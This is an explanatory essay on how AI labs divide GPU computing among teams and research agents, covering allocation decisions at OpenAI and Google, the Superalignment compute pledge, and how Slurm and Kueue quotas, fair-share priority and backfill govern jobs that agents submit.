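# AI research agents and the allocation of computing inside AI labs

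## What a lab's research cluster is and what runs on it

AI research agents are AI systems that write experiment code, submit it to a lab's computers, read the results and decide what to try next. They share the lab's clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, with human researchers. Time on these clusters is scarce, so labs ration it through budgets, quotas and scheduling software. Labs developed these arrangements when people, or simple scripts they had written, submitted all the work.

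Suppose a researcher tells an agent to find a better way of training a small model to do mathematics, then goes home for the night. By morning the agent has submitted forty training jobs to a cluster that other teams also use, and nobody looked at any of them before they ran. The decision to run them was shared among people and software. The researcher chose the goal, somebody higher up had given the team its share of the machines, a scheduling program ranked the jobs against other people's work, and the agent picked what went into each one.

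The case is invented but realistic. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, left an agent program named autoresearch working overnight on an AI model, and by his account it ran 37 experiments and improved performance by 19% (Fortune, 2026). *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent more than eight hours into an autonomous session, with six training runs in parallel and three timed checks on them pending. The agent was idle at that moment, while the GPUs were still running.

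### Clusters, jobs and GPU-hours

A cluster is a set of servers that share a fast network, so one program can run across many of them. A server, or node, in an AI cluster typically holds eight GPUs. Researchers submit a job, which is a request to run a program on a stated number of GPUs. A program called the scheduler sets when and where each job starts, based on quotas and priorities. An experiment is one or more jobs run to answer a research question.

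Cluster use is usually measured in GPU-hours, each of which is one GPU assigned to a job for one hour. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026), a report on an 800-GPU Japanese cluster, gives the example of a job that runs on four nodes, or 32 GPUs, for one hour and so uses 32 GPU-hours. Time when a GPU sits idle within a job also counts, because no one else can use that GPU.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two research clusters at Meta with 24,000 GPUs between them. Over 11 months these ran 4 million jobs and used more than 150 million GPU-hours, an average of roughly 37 GPU-hours a job. Users submitted about 7,200 jobs a day to the larger cluster and 4,400 to the smaller. If each of the forty overnight jobs took one eight-GPU node for two and a half hours, together they would use 800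 GPU-hours, only about 0.2% of the larger cluster's daily capacity. But both clusters ran at over 80% utilisation, and Kokolis and colleagues call them fully loaded, so another team is often queueing for the hours that one team's agent uses.

Four sorts of work matter here:

- A small experiment trains a model, usually a reduced one, for long enough to see whether some change helps.
- An evaluation does no training. It puts test questions to a finished or half-trained model and scores the answers.
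- In a reinforcement-learning (RL) run the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards whatever scored well. Much of the GPU time goes into generating the attempts.
- The final training run produces the version of a model that a company releases. It can include RL, so an RL run may be an experiment or a piece of the final product depending on what becomes of it.

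The most numerous jobs on a cluster can use very little of its GPU time. At Meta, over 90% of jobs fitted within a single server and used less than 10% of GPU time. On SAKURAONE, which served a single language-model project, Konishi and colleagues found that 76.9% of jobs ran on one node and used 1.8% of GPU time, while the 3.3% of jobs that ran on 17 nodes or more used 73.3%. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports the widest gap, in one of Shanghai AI Laboratory's clusters in 2023. Evaluations there made up 92.9% of jobs and used 0.8% of GPU time, while pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of text) made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94%.

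These logs don't show that experiments use little of the cluster's computing and released models use most of it. The Shanghai figures put all pretraining in one category, whether the run was a trial or a final run, and a trial can occupy hundreds of GPUs. Separating the two requires knowing which runs ended in a released model.

### Experiments against the final run

Companies rarely publish how much of their computing budget goes to final training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimated this share for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Press reports of investor documents gave $3 billion for training compute, plus $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which put research compute spending in 2024 at $2 billion and the total for research and development (R&D) at $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that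 OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied a cluster size of 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs by a run length of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Together, the final runs came to about 9.6% of the $5 billion.

Those ranges are wide. Multiplying the three low ends for GPT-4.5 gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion, which is still under a quarter of the total. The guess about amortisation matters even less. If OpenAI's research compute cost only $1 billion that year, the final runs' share would rise to about 12%. A more difficult problem is that the investor documents dated from September 2024 and relied on projections for the last quarter.

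Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, extended the estimate to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Here the total comes from the company, and the uncertainty lies mostly in the final runs. Denain and Wu start from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that each released model took to train and convert it to money:

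cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one GPU × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves, and Denain and Wu put it at 15% to 35% for pretraining. With their peak figure of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a model that took 10²⁴ operations needs 0.8 million GPU-hours at the top of that range and 1.9 million at the bottom. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, training it would cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of such values to get a range of estimates. They also tried matching each period's spending to models released a quarter later, since the computing comes before the release.

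| Company | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's figure is the least certain. It depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the final runs' share to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo research. The RL estimates are also uncertain, because RL uses GPUs less fully than pretraining does and the article uses a utilisation range of 5% to 20% in its main text but 1% to 10% in its appendix. The lower range would make the same RL run more expensive and raise the final runs' share. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only computing bought from outside suppliers.

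None of this changes the basic finding that final runs account for the smaller share. It is much less clear why the shares differ between companies. Denain and Wu test whether companies behind the frontier can skip experiments by copying what works. MiniMax fits that explanation but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a conclusion from three companies.

The remainder includes generating synthetic training data and training models that were never released, as well as experiments in the narrow sense. The shares are also shares of spending. The final run's share of the arithmetic performed would be higher, because experiments waste more of the hardware than a well-tuned final run does, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Spending is the better measure for the question of rationing, because a lab pays for a GPU-hour whether or not the chip is busy.

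Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) provides a counter-example. Pretraining SmolLM3, a small open model, took 276,480 GPU-hours for the main run and 161,280 for more than a hundred experiments, a restart and some debugging, so the main run used 63% of the total. These figures cover one project that reached release, by a team that already had a working recipe from its previous model, whereas a company's yearly total also includes failed projects. Still, they are a reason not to treat 10% as a fixed rule. OpenAI has also changed a good deal since the 2024 estimate. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026, including those for products, at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before.

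### The funnel

Labs spend so much on experiments because they can't predict by reasoning alone which ideas will improve a model. Hugging Face gives the example of scientific papers, which sound like ideal training data but can make small models worse. So teams first test each change with little computing. The standard test is an ablation, a run that changes one thing and keeps everything else fixed. Hugging Face's usual ablation trained a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 45 billion tokens, or fragments of text. It took about a day and a half on eight GPUs, or about 290 GPU-hours. The main run used about 950 times as many GPU-hours.

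A change that passes its test goes into the baseline, and the team tests the next change against that. Hugging Face calls this derisking, and its rule is never to change anything without first testing that it helps. The team starts with many runs that use little compute and ends with a few that use a lot. Moonshot's Kimi team, for instance, tested ideas for a trillion-parameter model on a 3-billion-parameter one.

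Small runs are better for ruling out ideas than for confirming them. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts at small scale is safe to discard, but one that helps may stop helping later, so it needs a longer trial on something closer to the real model. Even longer trials can miss problems. Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3's main run after a trillion tokens because of a problem that had not shown up earlier.

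Decisions of very different importance therefore go through the same queue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents now put in more working time than the company's research staff, but maintains that people still judge which ideas to pursue and decide what to scale. Even so, agents could supply most of the early candidates, and whoever supplies them determines what people get to choose from.

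### Sweeps and agents

Software has long submitted jobs in bulk. Training code has settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how far the model shifts at each step). A sweep runs the same code many times with different values for these settings. On clusters that use Slurm, a widely used scheduler, a single command can submit an array of near-identical jobs. SchedMD's *Job Array Support*, part of the Slurm documentation, mentions arrays of millions of tasks submitted in milliseconds, if the administrators' limits allow it.

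It is also not new for software to choose which runs continue. *Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (2023) describes successive halving, a method that repeatedly stops the weaker runs and gives the rest more time. For example, 81 settings might each get one GPU-hour. The best 27 then continue to a total of three hours each, the best nine to nine hours, the best three to 27, and the best one to 81. This takes 297 GPU-hours, against 6,561 for running all 81 to the end. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018) adapted the method to large clusters by promoting promising settings without waiting for the slow ones to finish. Google has a standing service for this kind of search, called Vizier. Song, Perel and colleagues describe it as the company's de facto tool for the job in *Open Source Vizier* (2022). It had tuned more than 70 million objectives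 by the time of *The Vizier Gaussian Process Bandit Algorithm* (2024).

A sweep can only run experiments within a space that a person has defined. That person writes a file that fixes the code, the settings that vary and the range of each, so anyone who reads it knows every experiment that could run. A research agent has no such file. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) make the same distinction in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. Their agent came up with its own hypotheses and implemented each one by rewriting the model's code. Over ten weeks, it submitted about 150 jobs to a shared university cluster and used about 2,400 GPU-hours.

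They limited it to one job at a time, so that each result had one clear cause. Other designs do not have this limit. In *Athanor* (2026), a system for research on improving models after pretraining, several agents read a shared record of everyone's results and submit training and evaluation jobs by command. The command returns immediately, so an agent can start on its next idea while its last job is still in the queue.

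### What it would mean for people to decide

People have substantive control over experiments when their informed choices determine which ones run and they could have chosen otherwise. A researcher who approves forty jobs without knowing what is in them lacks this control because the choice isn't informed. A researcher who understands all forty but has no practical way to refuse them also lacks it.

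The number of jobs is the easiest thing to limit and often the least important. In the Shanghai cluster, cancelling half of the evaluations would have removed 46% of all jobs but freed only 0.4% of the GPU time. Other teams lose the GPU-hours that jobs use, and a budget can cap those hours without anyone knowing what the jobs test. People can also free GPU-hours by stopping a job early. On SAKURAONE, jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of GPU time. Konishi and colleagues attribute this largely to people who set a generous maximum length, watched the training curves and stopped a run once it had converged or was no longer useful.

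It is harder to tell who chose the research direction. Safdar and Saadeldin list all nine human interventions in their ten weeks. People wrote the brief, set the budget, moved the work on to harder problems and ended it, but they did not pick any hypotheses. Yet when they offered five example directions for the last phase, the agent tried versions of all five. They had also told it to keep a change only if it beat the current best, and Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of its preference for small, safe steps to that rule.

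So people can steer much of the research without choosing any individual experiment. The researcher who went home at seven may have set the direction, and the team's quota may have capped the GPU-hours, while the agent chose all forty jobs. But the agent's choices also affect later work, because the next morning's choice of direction will rest on the results of those jobs.

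## How labs divide computing among teams

A team's allocation is the amount of computing that a lab's leadership grants it for a period, often a quarter. The forty overnight jobs used computing from such an allocation. Before the researcher prompted the agent, someone had decided how many GPUs the team could use, and someone more senior had decided how much of the company's computing would go to research rather than to products.

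OpenAI's executives have described these decisions in several interviews. Similarly detailed first-hand accounts from Anthropic, Meta, xAI and today's Google DeepMind don't seem to be public, so it is hard to know how typical OpenAI is. Google staff have described two older internal systems that worked very differently from OpenAI's.

### Who decides at OpenAI

In a podcast interview that Business Insider reported on in October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described how the company divided its computing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, decided the split between products and research. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, divided research's share among projects. Below them, a small team reassigned GPUs day to day. When a new project needed GPUs, its researchers asked a member of that team,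 who looked for projects that were winding down and reassigned theirs.

The first split is difficult because both sides want the same chips, and a GPU that is serving customers isn't training anything. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reports a video in which Brockman said that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to launch features and invest in research. But product revenue also pays for the researchers' machines. BestHub's *OpenAI's Internal Power Struggle* reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made this point in an internal email about OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023. He described the research and applications groups as competing for GPUs, and argued that the researchers would have had fewer without the applications group. A lab that gave all its chips to research might therefore be able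 to afford less research the following year.

Leaders can also drop a product altogether. When Kantrowitz interviewed Brockman in 2026 (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*), OpenAI had shut down video generation and was preparing a single "superapp" for business and coding.

Chen described how OpenAI divided computing within research in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview on the Core Memory podcast. Every one to two months, he and Pachocki went through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, tried to understand each one and ranked them. Chen said the ranking made the priorities clear to the roughly 500 people in the research organisation, and that allocating computing was one way to communicate those priorities. The hardest decisions were about projects that OpenAI couldn't fund at the time. He also agreed that people tried to get GPUs through backroom deals, so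 the spreadsheet probably didn't fully reflect who used them.

Even if Chen and Pachocki had spent a full 40-hour week on each review, they would have had only eight minutes for each of the 300 projects. Eight minutes is enough to judge whether a line of research deserves more machines, especially with advice from the managers involved, but not to look at the individual experiments.

By June 2026, OpenAI was trying to do more "directive" allocation, Chen said in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), an interview for the Latent Space podcast. In this approach, leaders give large blocks of computing to a few big bets, perhaps three to five from each research organisation. He named three broad areas of research, which were pretraining, RL, and alignment together with post-training (the work done on a model after pretraining). If each area has its own organisation, that makes nine to fifteen bets.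 Managers also get flexible pools of computing, which they can give to whatever they believe in or use to adjust the leaders' allocations.

This gives OpenAI's top researchers more control over the few largest projects and managers more control over the rest. How much more the managers control depends on the size of the flexible pools, which Chen didn't give. If the pools make up 5% of research computing, the top researchers still allocate nearly all of it project by project, but if the pools make up half, managers decide a great deal.

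Chen said that researchers with strong evidence had changed the leaders' minds, and that parts of the core roadmap began as work that no senior person was directing. Such evidence usually comes from experiments, so researchers need some computing before they have results to show, and a flexible pool can provide it.

### Leaders, fixed shares and markets

At OpenAI, leaders decide which teams get computing. A lab could instead give each team a fixed share of its machines, or hand out credits and let teams bid for computing in an internal market. Real systems mix these methods, but each has a different effect on a large project that may well fail.

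Leaders can back such a project by choosing to. Chen's example is OpenAI's work on reasoning, which led to o1, a model trained to work through a problem before answering. Pretraining and post-training were already going well, and people at the company asked why it should invest in something else. Chen credits Pachocki, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and others with the conviction to push the work, and says it still took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind it. Chen helps make these decisions, though, and chose this example after the outcome was known. Leaders can also back bad ideas, and the public hears much less about those.

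The other weakness is the amount of information the operator needs. In *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025, first published in 2009), Stokely, Winget and colleagues argue that setting quotas by hand works for small, uniform systems but scales poorly, because the operator has to know what every team needs and which substitutes it could accept. In their view, the usual result is shortages in some places, idle machines in others, and unhappy users.

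Fixed shares need much less information, and they protect work that has no powerful supporter, but they make large projects slow. Suppose a lab has 20,000 GPUs and 20 teams with equal shares of 1,000. One team wants to train a model on half the cluster for 30 days. The run would take at least 300 days on the team's own share, and by then the idea might be out of date. The team could borrow from others, but then the shares would no longer be fixed, and someone would have to decide who lends.

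Markets are an old way to divide computing time. Ivan Sutherland, a computer scientist then at Harvard, described one in *A futures market in computer time* (1968). Users bid for time on a shared computer in an artificial currency, and more important projects received more of the currency. The price of an hour rose and fell with demand. Sutherland claimed that the auction avoided the swings in use that often came with monthly time allotments.

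Google's experiment was much larger. Stokely and colleagues auctioned quotas, meaning the right to use a certain amount of computing over a long period, among the company's engineering teams. The goods were resources such as processors, memory and disk in particular clusters, rather than GPUs. Each team named one or more bundles that would suit it equally well and the most it would pay for any of them. The auction then ran by computer:

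1. Each type of resource starts at a reserve price, which depends on how heavily people already use it.
2. For each team, the program finds the cheapest acceptable bundle at current prices. If even that costs more than the team's limit, the team drops out.
3. The program adds up the demand. Wherever demand exceeds supply, it raises the price by min(α × excess demand, δ), where α is a small constant and δ is the largest rise allowed in one round.
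4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until nothing is over-subscribed. All the winners then pay the same price per unit of a given resource.

Suppose an auction covers two clusters, A and B, each with 100 GPUs and a starting price of one credit per GPU. The first team wants 80 GPUs in either cluster and would pay up to 200 credits. The second would pay up to 160, but it needs 80 GPUs in A because its data is there. If both teams begin by asking for A, demand there is 160 GPUs and the price rises. B is now cheaper, so the program moves the first team to B. Both teams get the GPUs they need, without a manager having to know which team could move.

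A third team now joins the auction with 300 credits and wants all 200 GPUs for one big run. Prices in both clusters climb to just over 1.5 credits per GPU, so the run costs more than 300 credits and the team drops out, although it had more to spend than either rival. It gets nothing, because the auction gives a team its whole bundle or none of it. This rule helps large projects by ensuring that a team never pays for only half the machines it needs. But a large project wins only if its credits exceed the combined credits of everyone it would displace.

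Finding the prices took a few minutes with about 100 bidders and 100 kinds of resource. In preliminary results, Stokely and colleagues found that teams moved from congested clusters to emptier ones, while some paid large premiums to stay where they were. They attributed the difference to how much engineering work a move would take. This is good evidence that prices can spread ordinary work around a company's machines. The auction wasn't meant to pick research, so the results don't show whether a market would pick the right projects.

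David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and then co-led the research lab Google Brain, thinks Brain's internal market for computing did damage, as he explained in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* in 2024. Under what he calls the Brain Credit Marketplace, everyone had credits and bought chips at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work. Meanwhile, OpenAI was concentrating its machines on GPT-3, the large language model it released in 2020. Luan had worried at the time that Google would build such a model first, because it had the chips and the people who had invented the underlying technology. One of those people, Noam Shazeer, was already talking about models with a trillion parameters. Luan thinks Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs, the AI chips it designs.

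This account comes from one person, who had worked on both sides. It doesn't separate the effect of the credits from the effects of everything else about Google Brain, which he also describes as a place where small groups of friends wrote papers together. Still, the mechanism makes sense. If credits are spread thinly, a project that needs a large part of the cluster needs many people to give up their credits, and each of them has other work they would rather run.

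A market doesn't have to spread computing thinly, however. Google's leaders could have given Shazeer enough credits to buy half the TPUs at the going price. Sutherland's system likewise gave important projects more money so they could buy more computer time. Somebody has to decide how many credits each team starts with, and for a very large project that decision largely determines how much computing it gets. The market mainly determines which machines the project gets and at what price.

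A team could also save up its budget. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* (2007) reports on auctions for two shared research facilities, PlanetLab and a testbed for sensor networks. Very uneven usage led to large differences in budgets, which a tax on savings reduced. Such a tax would also fall on a team saving for one big run. Some users would not or could not accept the uncertainty of an auction, so the facilities added a "buy-it-now" option at a higher price. A team planning a months-long training run would clearly need a similar option.

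Having leaders decide looks like the best of these methods for a lab that wants to make a few very large bets, and Luan's account suggests that OpenAI benefited from it. It disadvantages teams that the leaders don't favour, or favour only in public.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 people and moved its members elsewhere in the company.

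Half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got its computing from the company's regular budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. OpenAI researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra GPUs between the quarterly meetings, but leaders routinely turned this team down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

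One of Kahn's sources added that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. The team didn't know which of several schedules it was on. The last row below is one way of filling in the source's third possibility, in which most of the computing would arrive at the end:

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
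| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 2% | 2% | 2% | 14% |

These readings differ by a factor of ten in the first year, the only year the team existed. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 2% and been on schedule. The sources' statement that the team never got near 20% therefore doesn't prove by itself that OpenAI had broken its word by May 2024. The refused requests are stronger evidence against OpenAI, because a company that meant to reach 20% had little reason to keep turning the team down when the team's share was so far below that.

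The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Even on the most generous reading, the team's share of OpenAI's computing would have shrunk quickly as the company added more. If a company's computing triples every year, a fifth of the original amount is about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and under 1% after three.

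Kahn's sources disagree about when the shortage began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman as chief executive. Altman returned after the staff rebelled, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its computing. Another source said that the shortage had been there from the start. On either account, the public promise did little to help the team get GPUs. If the five are right, the team's access depended heavily on Sutskever's influence, but if the other source is right, the pledge may never have made it into the budget.

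In August 2024 Altman restated the commitment on X as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. This version is harder to check than the original because someone must decide which work counts as safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests might count, and so might testing a product before release.

An announced allocation of computing is binding only if someone measures it and can enforce it. For OpenAI's Superalignment team, this would have required a stated number of GPU-hours each quarter, a scheduler quota to reserve them, and someone outside the competing teams who could see the usage and object. OpenAI's budget process could have done this, but the people who ran it could also refuse the team's requests.

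### What an allocation controls when agents submit the jobs

For most teams, the allocation works as a ceiling. A team with 500 GPUs for a 13-week quarter, for example, has 1,092,000 GPU-hours. It could use them for about 3,800 experiments the size of Hugging Face's usual ablation, about 55,000 jobs of 20 GPU-hours each, like the forty that ran overnight, or a single run. The leaders who granted the allocation would see the same total in each case.

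Before research agents, a team's experiments were limited by its researchers' time as well as its computing allocation. Ten researchers who wanted to run 3,800 separate ablations in a quarter would each have to design, launch and interpret nearly 30 a week. They could fill the machines with sweeps instead, but a person still had to define each sweep. Agents loosen the limit on time, so the allocation becomes the main limit on how many experiments a team can run, apart from the computing that the agents themselves use.

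A team quota works well to limit harm to other teams whether a person or an agent submits the jobs, and the leaders don't need to know which. As long as the quota holds, an agent that launches a thousand useless experiments wastes only its own team's GPU-hours.

A team's computing limit can change, however. OpenAI's researchers could ask for flex compute in 2024, and its managers had flexible pools in 2026. A team whose agents use up the quarter's allocation by the sixth week has an obvious reason to ask for more, though the request can still be refused. The team will probably also have a longer list of promising results to show than it would have had before it used agents.

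Leaders can also assign computing to a particular purpose. When Chen gives a block of GPUs to a bet on RL, he limits what an agent working on that bet should try. But thousands of different experiments fit within that limit. A manager has to look at the jobs, not just the allocation, to learn which experiments the agent ran, or whether a run counted against the RL project's allocation had much to do with RL.

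Leaders cannot use a limit on a team's computing to remove only the weak experiments. If they halve the team's allocation, the agent runs roughly half as many jobs of the same size, and it chooses which ones to run unless a researcher steps in.

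## How a scheduler decides which job runs next

An allocation limits what an agent can run only after someone has entered it in the scheduler as a quota. The first of the forty overnight jobs needs eight GPUs for two and a half hours, and the agent submits it at nine in the evening, when the cluster is full. The job might start within minutes or wait for days, depending on rules that administrators set long before and that the scheduler applies automatically.

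Two open-source systems show how this works. Slurm comes from scientific supercomputing, and both Meta clusters described earlier run it. Kueue adds job queues and quotas to Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many servers.

### Quotas, order and placement

In Kueue, an administrator gives each team a queue with a set amount of computing, and a job waits until its queue has enough left. Kueue's *Administer Cluster Quotas* explains that queues in the same "cohort" can also borrow quota that the others aren't using. Suppose two teams have 100 GPUs each, and one is using 96 when its research agent submits a job that needs eight. The team's own quota is four GPUs short, but if the other team is using only 60, the job can borrow those four and start. Google Cloud's *Implement a Job queuing system with quota sharing between namespaces on GKE* sets up two teams this way and adds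 a third pool of machines for overflow.

Meta's Slurm clusters similarly limit how many GPUs each group of users can have. Kokolis and colleagues say the limit comes from the project's allocation.

A job that fits its quota still competes with the other jobs in the queue. Kueue offers two ways to order jobs of equal priority. Under StrictFIFO, the oldest job blocks the ones behind it until it fits. Under BestEffortFIFO, a newer job can start first if there is room for it but not for the older one.

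Slurm applies more criteria, which SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* lists in order. Slurm first considers jobs that can preempt others, then jobs with a reservation, then jobs in a higher-tier partition (a named group of servers with its own rules). It compares priority scores only among jobs that tie on all three, and breaks any remaining ties by submission time. If an administrator puts one team's jobs in the top tier, they will therefore usually run before jobs in lower tiers, regardless of priority score.

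The last step is to choose the servers. Slurm does this itself, and at Meta it places the parts of a job close together on the network where possible. Kueue leaves the choice to the Kubernetes scheduler. A training job usually needs all of its GPUs at once, so a 64-GPU job can't start on 56. Those 56 sit idle until eight more come free, unless the scheduler can run smaller jobs on them.

### The priority score

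Slurm's priority score is a weighted sum. Leaving out the less common terms, it is:

priority = w₁ × age + w₂ × fair-share + w₃ × size + w₄ × partition + w₅ × QOS

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and administrators choose the weights. The age factor grows with the time a job has waited. The size factor grows with the number of servers or processors the job requests, although administrators can reverse this to favour small jobs. QOS, short for quality of service, is Slurm's form of priority class. Fair-share compares a group's recent use with the share it was allotted.

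A lab applies its policy by setting the weights. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, gives the partition the most weight, followed by fair-share and then waiting time. The University of Bern's cluster gives fair-share the most weight, according to UBELIX's *Fair Share*.

An older edition of SchedMD's page, Slurm's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, gives the classic formula for the fair-share factor:

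F = 2^(−U/S)

A group's factor is 2^(−U/S), where S is its assigned share of the machine and U is its share of recent use. A group that has used exactly its share gets 0.5, and one that has used nothing gets 1. Suppose two teams each have half the machine (S = 0.5), and the first has had 80% of recent use and the second 20%. The first team's factor is 2^(−1.6), or about 0.33, and the second's is 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76.

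How much this matters depends on the weights. One of SchedMD's sample configurations gives fair-share a weight of 10,000, gives age, size and partition 1,000 each, and ignores QOS. With those settings, fair-share adds about 3,300 points to the first team's jobs and 7,600 to the second's, while the other factors can add at most 3,000 in total. A job from the first team would therefore rank below a small job that the second team submitted a minute ago, even if the first team's job had waited two weeks, requested the entire machine and was in the highest-priority partition.

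The formula does not include the number of waiting jobs. If the first team's agent submits 400 jobs instead of 40, each job still gets a factor of 0.33, and every job that runs adds to the team's use and lowers its factor. This protects against an agent that submits far more jobs than people do.

The penalty wears off, however, because Slurm discounts past use with a half-life, seven days by default, so an hour used a week ago counts half as much as an hour used now. If the cluster stays full, and the first team stops running jobs while the second takes all the computing, the two teams' discounted use is equal after just under five days, and the first team's share falls from 80% to 40% in a week. Administrators who want heavy users to wait longer can lengthen the half-life. They can also turn off the discounting and reset everyone's use at fixed intervals, such as every month or quarter.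 A quarterly reset would suit a lab that allocates computing by the quarter.

Slurm made Fair Tree its default in version 19.05, replacing the classic formula. SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* describes the method, which calculates S/U for each group and ranks groups at the same level by that value. In the example above, the first team gets 0.625 and the second 2.5. Slurm therefore ranks every user in the second team above every user in the first, even a member of the first team who has run no jobs. The classic formula can produce the same order but doesn't guarantee it.

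### When agents have their own accounts

Fair-share protects people only if the shares belong to the right groups. Suppose four researchers use a cluster that gives every account an equal share, so each has a quarter. Twelve agents then get accounts of their own, which makes sixteen shares of 6.25% each. The researchers' combined share falls from the whole cluster to a quarter, even though nobody has cut a budget or changed a weight.

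Who loses depends on who runs the agents. If each of the four researchers runs three, each still controls a quarter of the cluster, though most of that quarter now goes through accounts whose jobs an agent chooses. If one researcher runs all twelve, she controls 13 of the 16 shares, or 81%. The fair-share factor of a colleague who keeps using 10% of the cluster then drops from 0.76 to 0.33, and the scheduler treats him as a heavy user because his share has shrunk from 25% to about 6%.

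According to UBELIX, every participating account has a claim to the same amount of resources, so the division there depends on what counts as an account and who can open one.

The remedy is to nest the shares. In Slurm, accounts can sit inside other accounts, and a user's share of the machine is a product:

S = (user's shares ÷ shares of all users in the account) × (account's shares ÷ shares of all sibling accounts) × …

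If each researcher has a parent account worth a quarter of the cluster, and one of them adds three agents to hers, her share of the account falls from all of it to a quarter. She and her agents each get a sixteenth of the cluster, and the account still gets a quarter in total. Adding a hundred agents would shrink the shares within her account without taking anything from her colleagues. Kueue users can do something similar. Red Hat's *Using cohorts* describes setting one limit for a whole group of queues.

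When accounts are nested, Slurm's classic method lowers the priority of everyone on a team's account if one member uses it heavily. In one Slurm example, two users share an account entitled to 10% of the machine. One has used 25% of the machine and gets a priority factor of 0.02. The other has never run a job but still gets only 0.125. If the heavy user were an agent, a researcher submitting her first experiment of the month could find it near the back of the queue.

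Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, studied a Harvard University cluster with about 2,000 GPUs, the only cluster for which there are good public figures on agents. Agents there work through their users' own accounts, and fair-share applies to each professor's research group, so an agent can't increase the group's share. But the scheduler also can't distinguish an agent's jobs from its user's, and Zheng and colleagues had to infer which was which from the programs that had launched them. They want clusters to recognise agents as users in their own right. An administrator could then cap an agent's jobs or rank them below the group's human submissions, as long as the agent's account is inside the group's.

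### Idle GPUs and long queues

Fair-share sets the order of the queue but does not cap use. SchedMD states that a group over its share keeps its access, and that its jobs run "when the machine would otherwise go idle". On many nights, that idle time may be enough to run every job an agent submits.

Much of this capacity comes from gaps that large jobs leave. Say a cluster has 64 GPUs, 40 of them are busy for the next four hours, and the job at the head of the queue needs all 64. Without other work, the remaining 24 GPUs would sit idle for those four hours. Slurm fills such gaps by backfill, which SchedMD's *Scheduling Configuration Guide* describes. It works down the queue in priority order and starts any job that won't delay the expected start of a higher-priority one. Three of the agent's eight-GPU jobs will finish in two and a half hours, so Slurm can run them on the idle GPUs now without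 delaying the 64-GPU job's expected start, even though they rank below it.

Backfill depends on the time limit that the submitter states. If the agent had asked for 24 hours per job to be safe, Slurm would have started none of the jobs, because their time limits would have run past the large job's start time. An agent that states short, accurate limits will get more GPU time than a researcher who always asks for the maximum.

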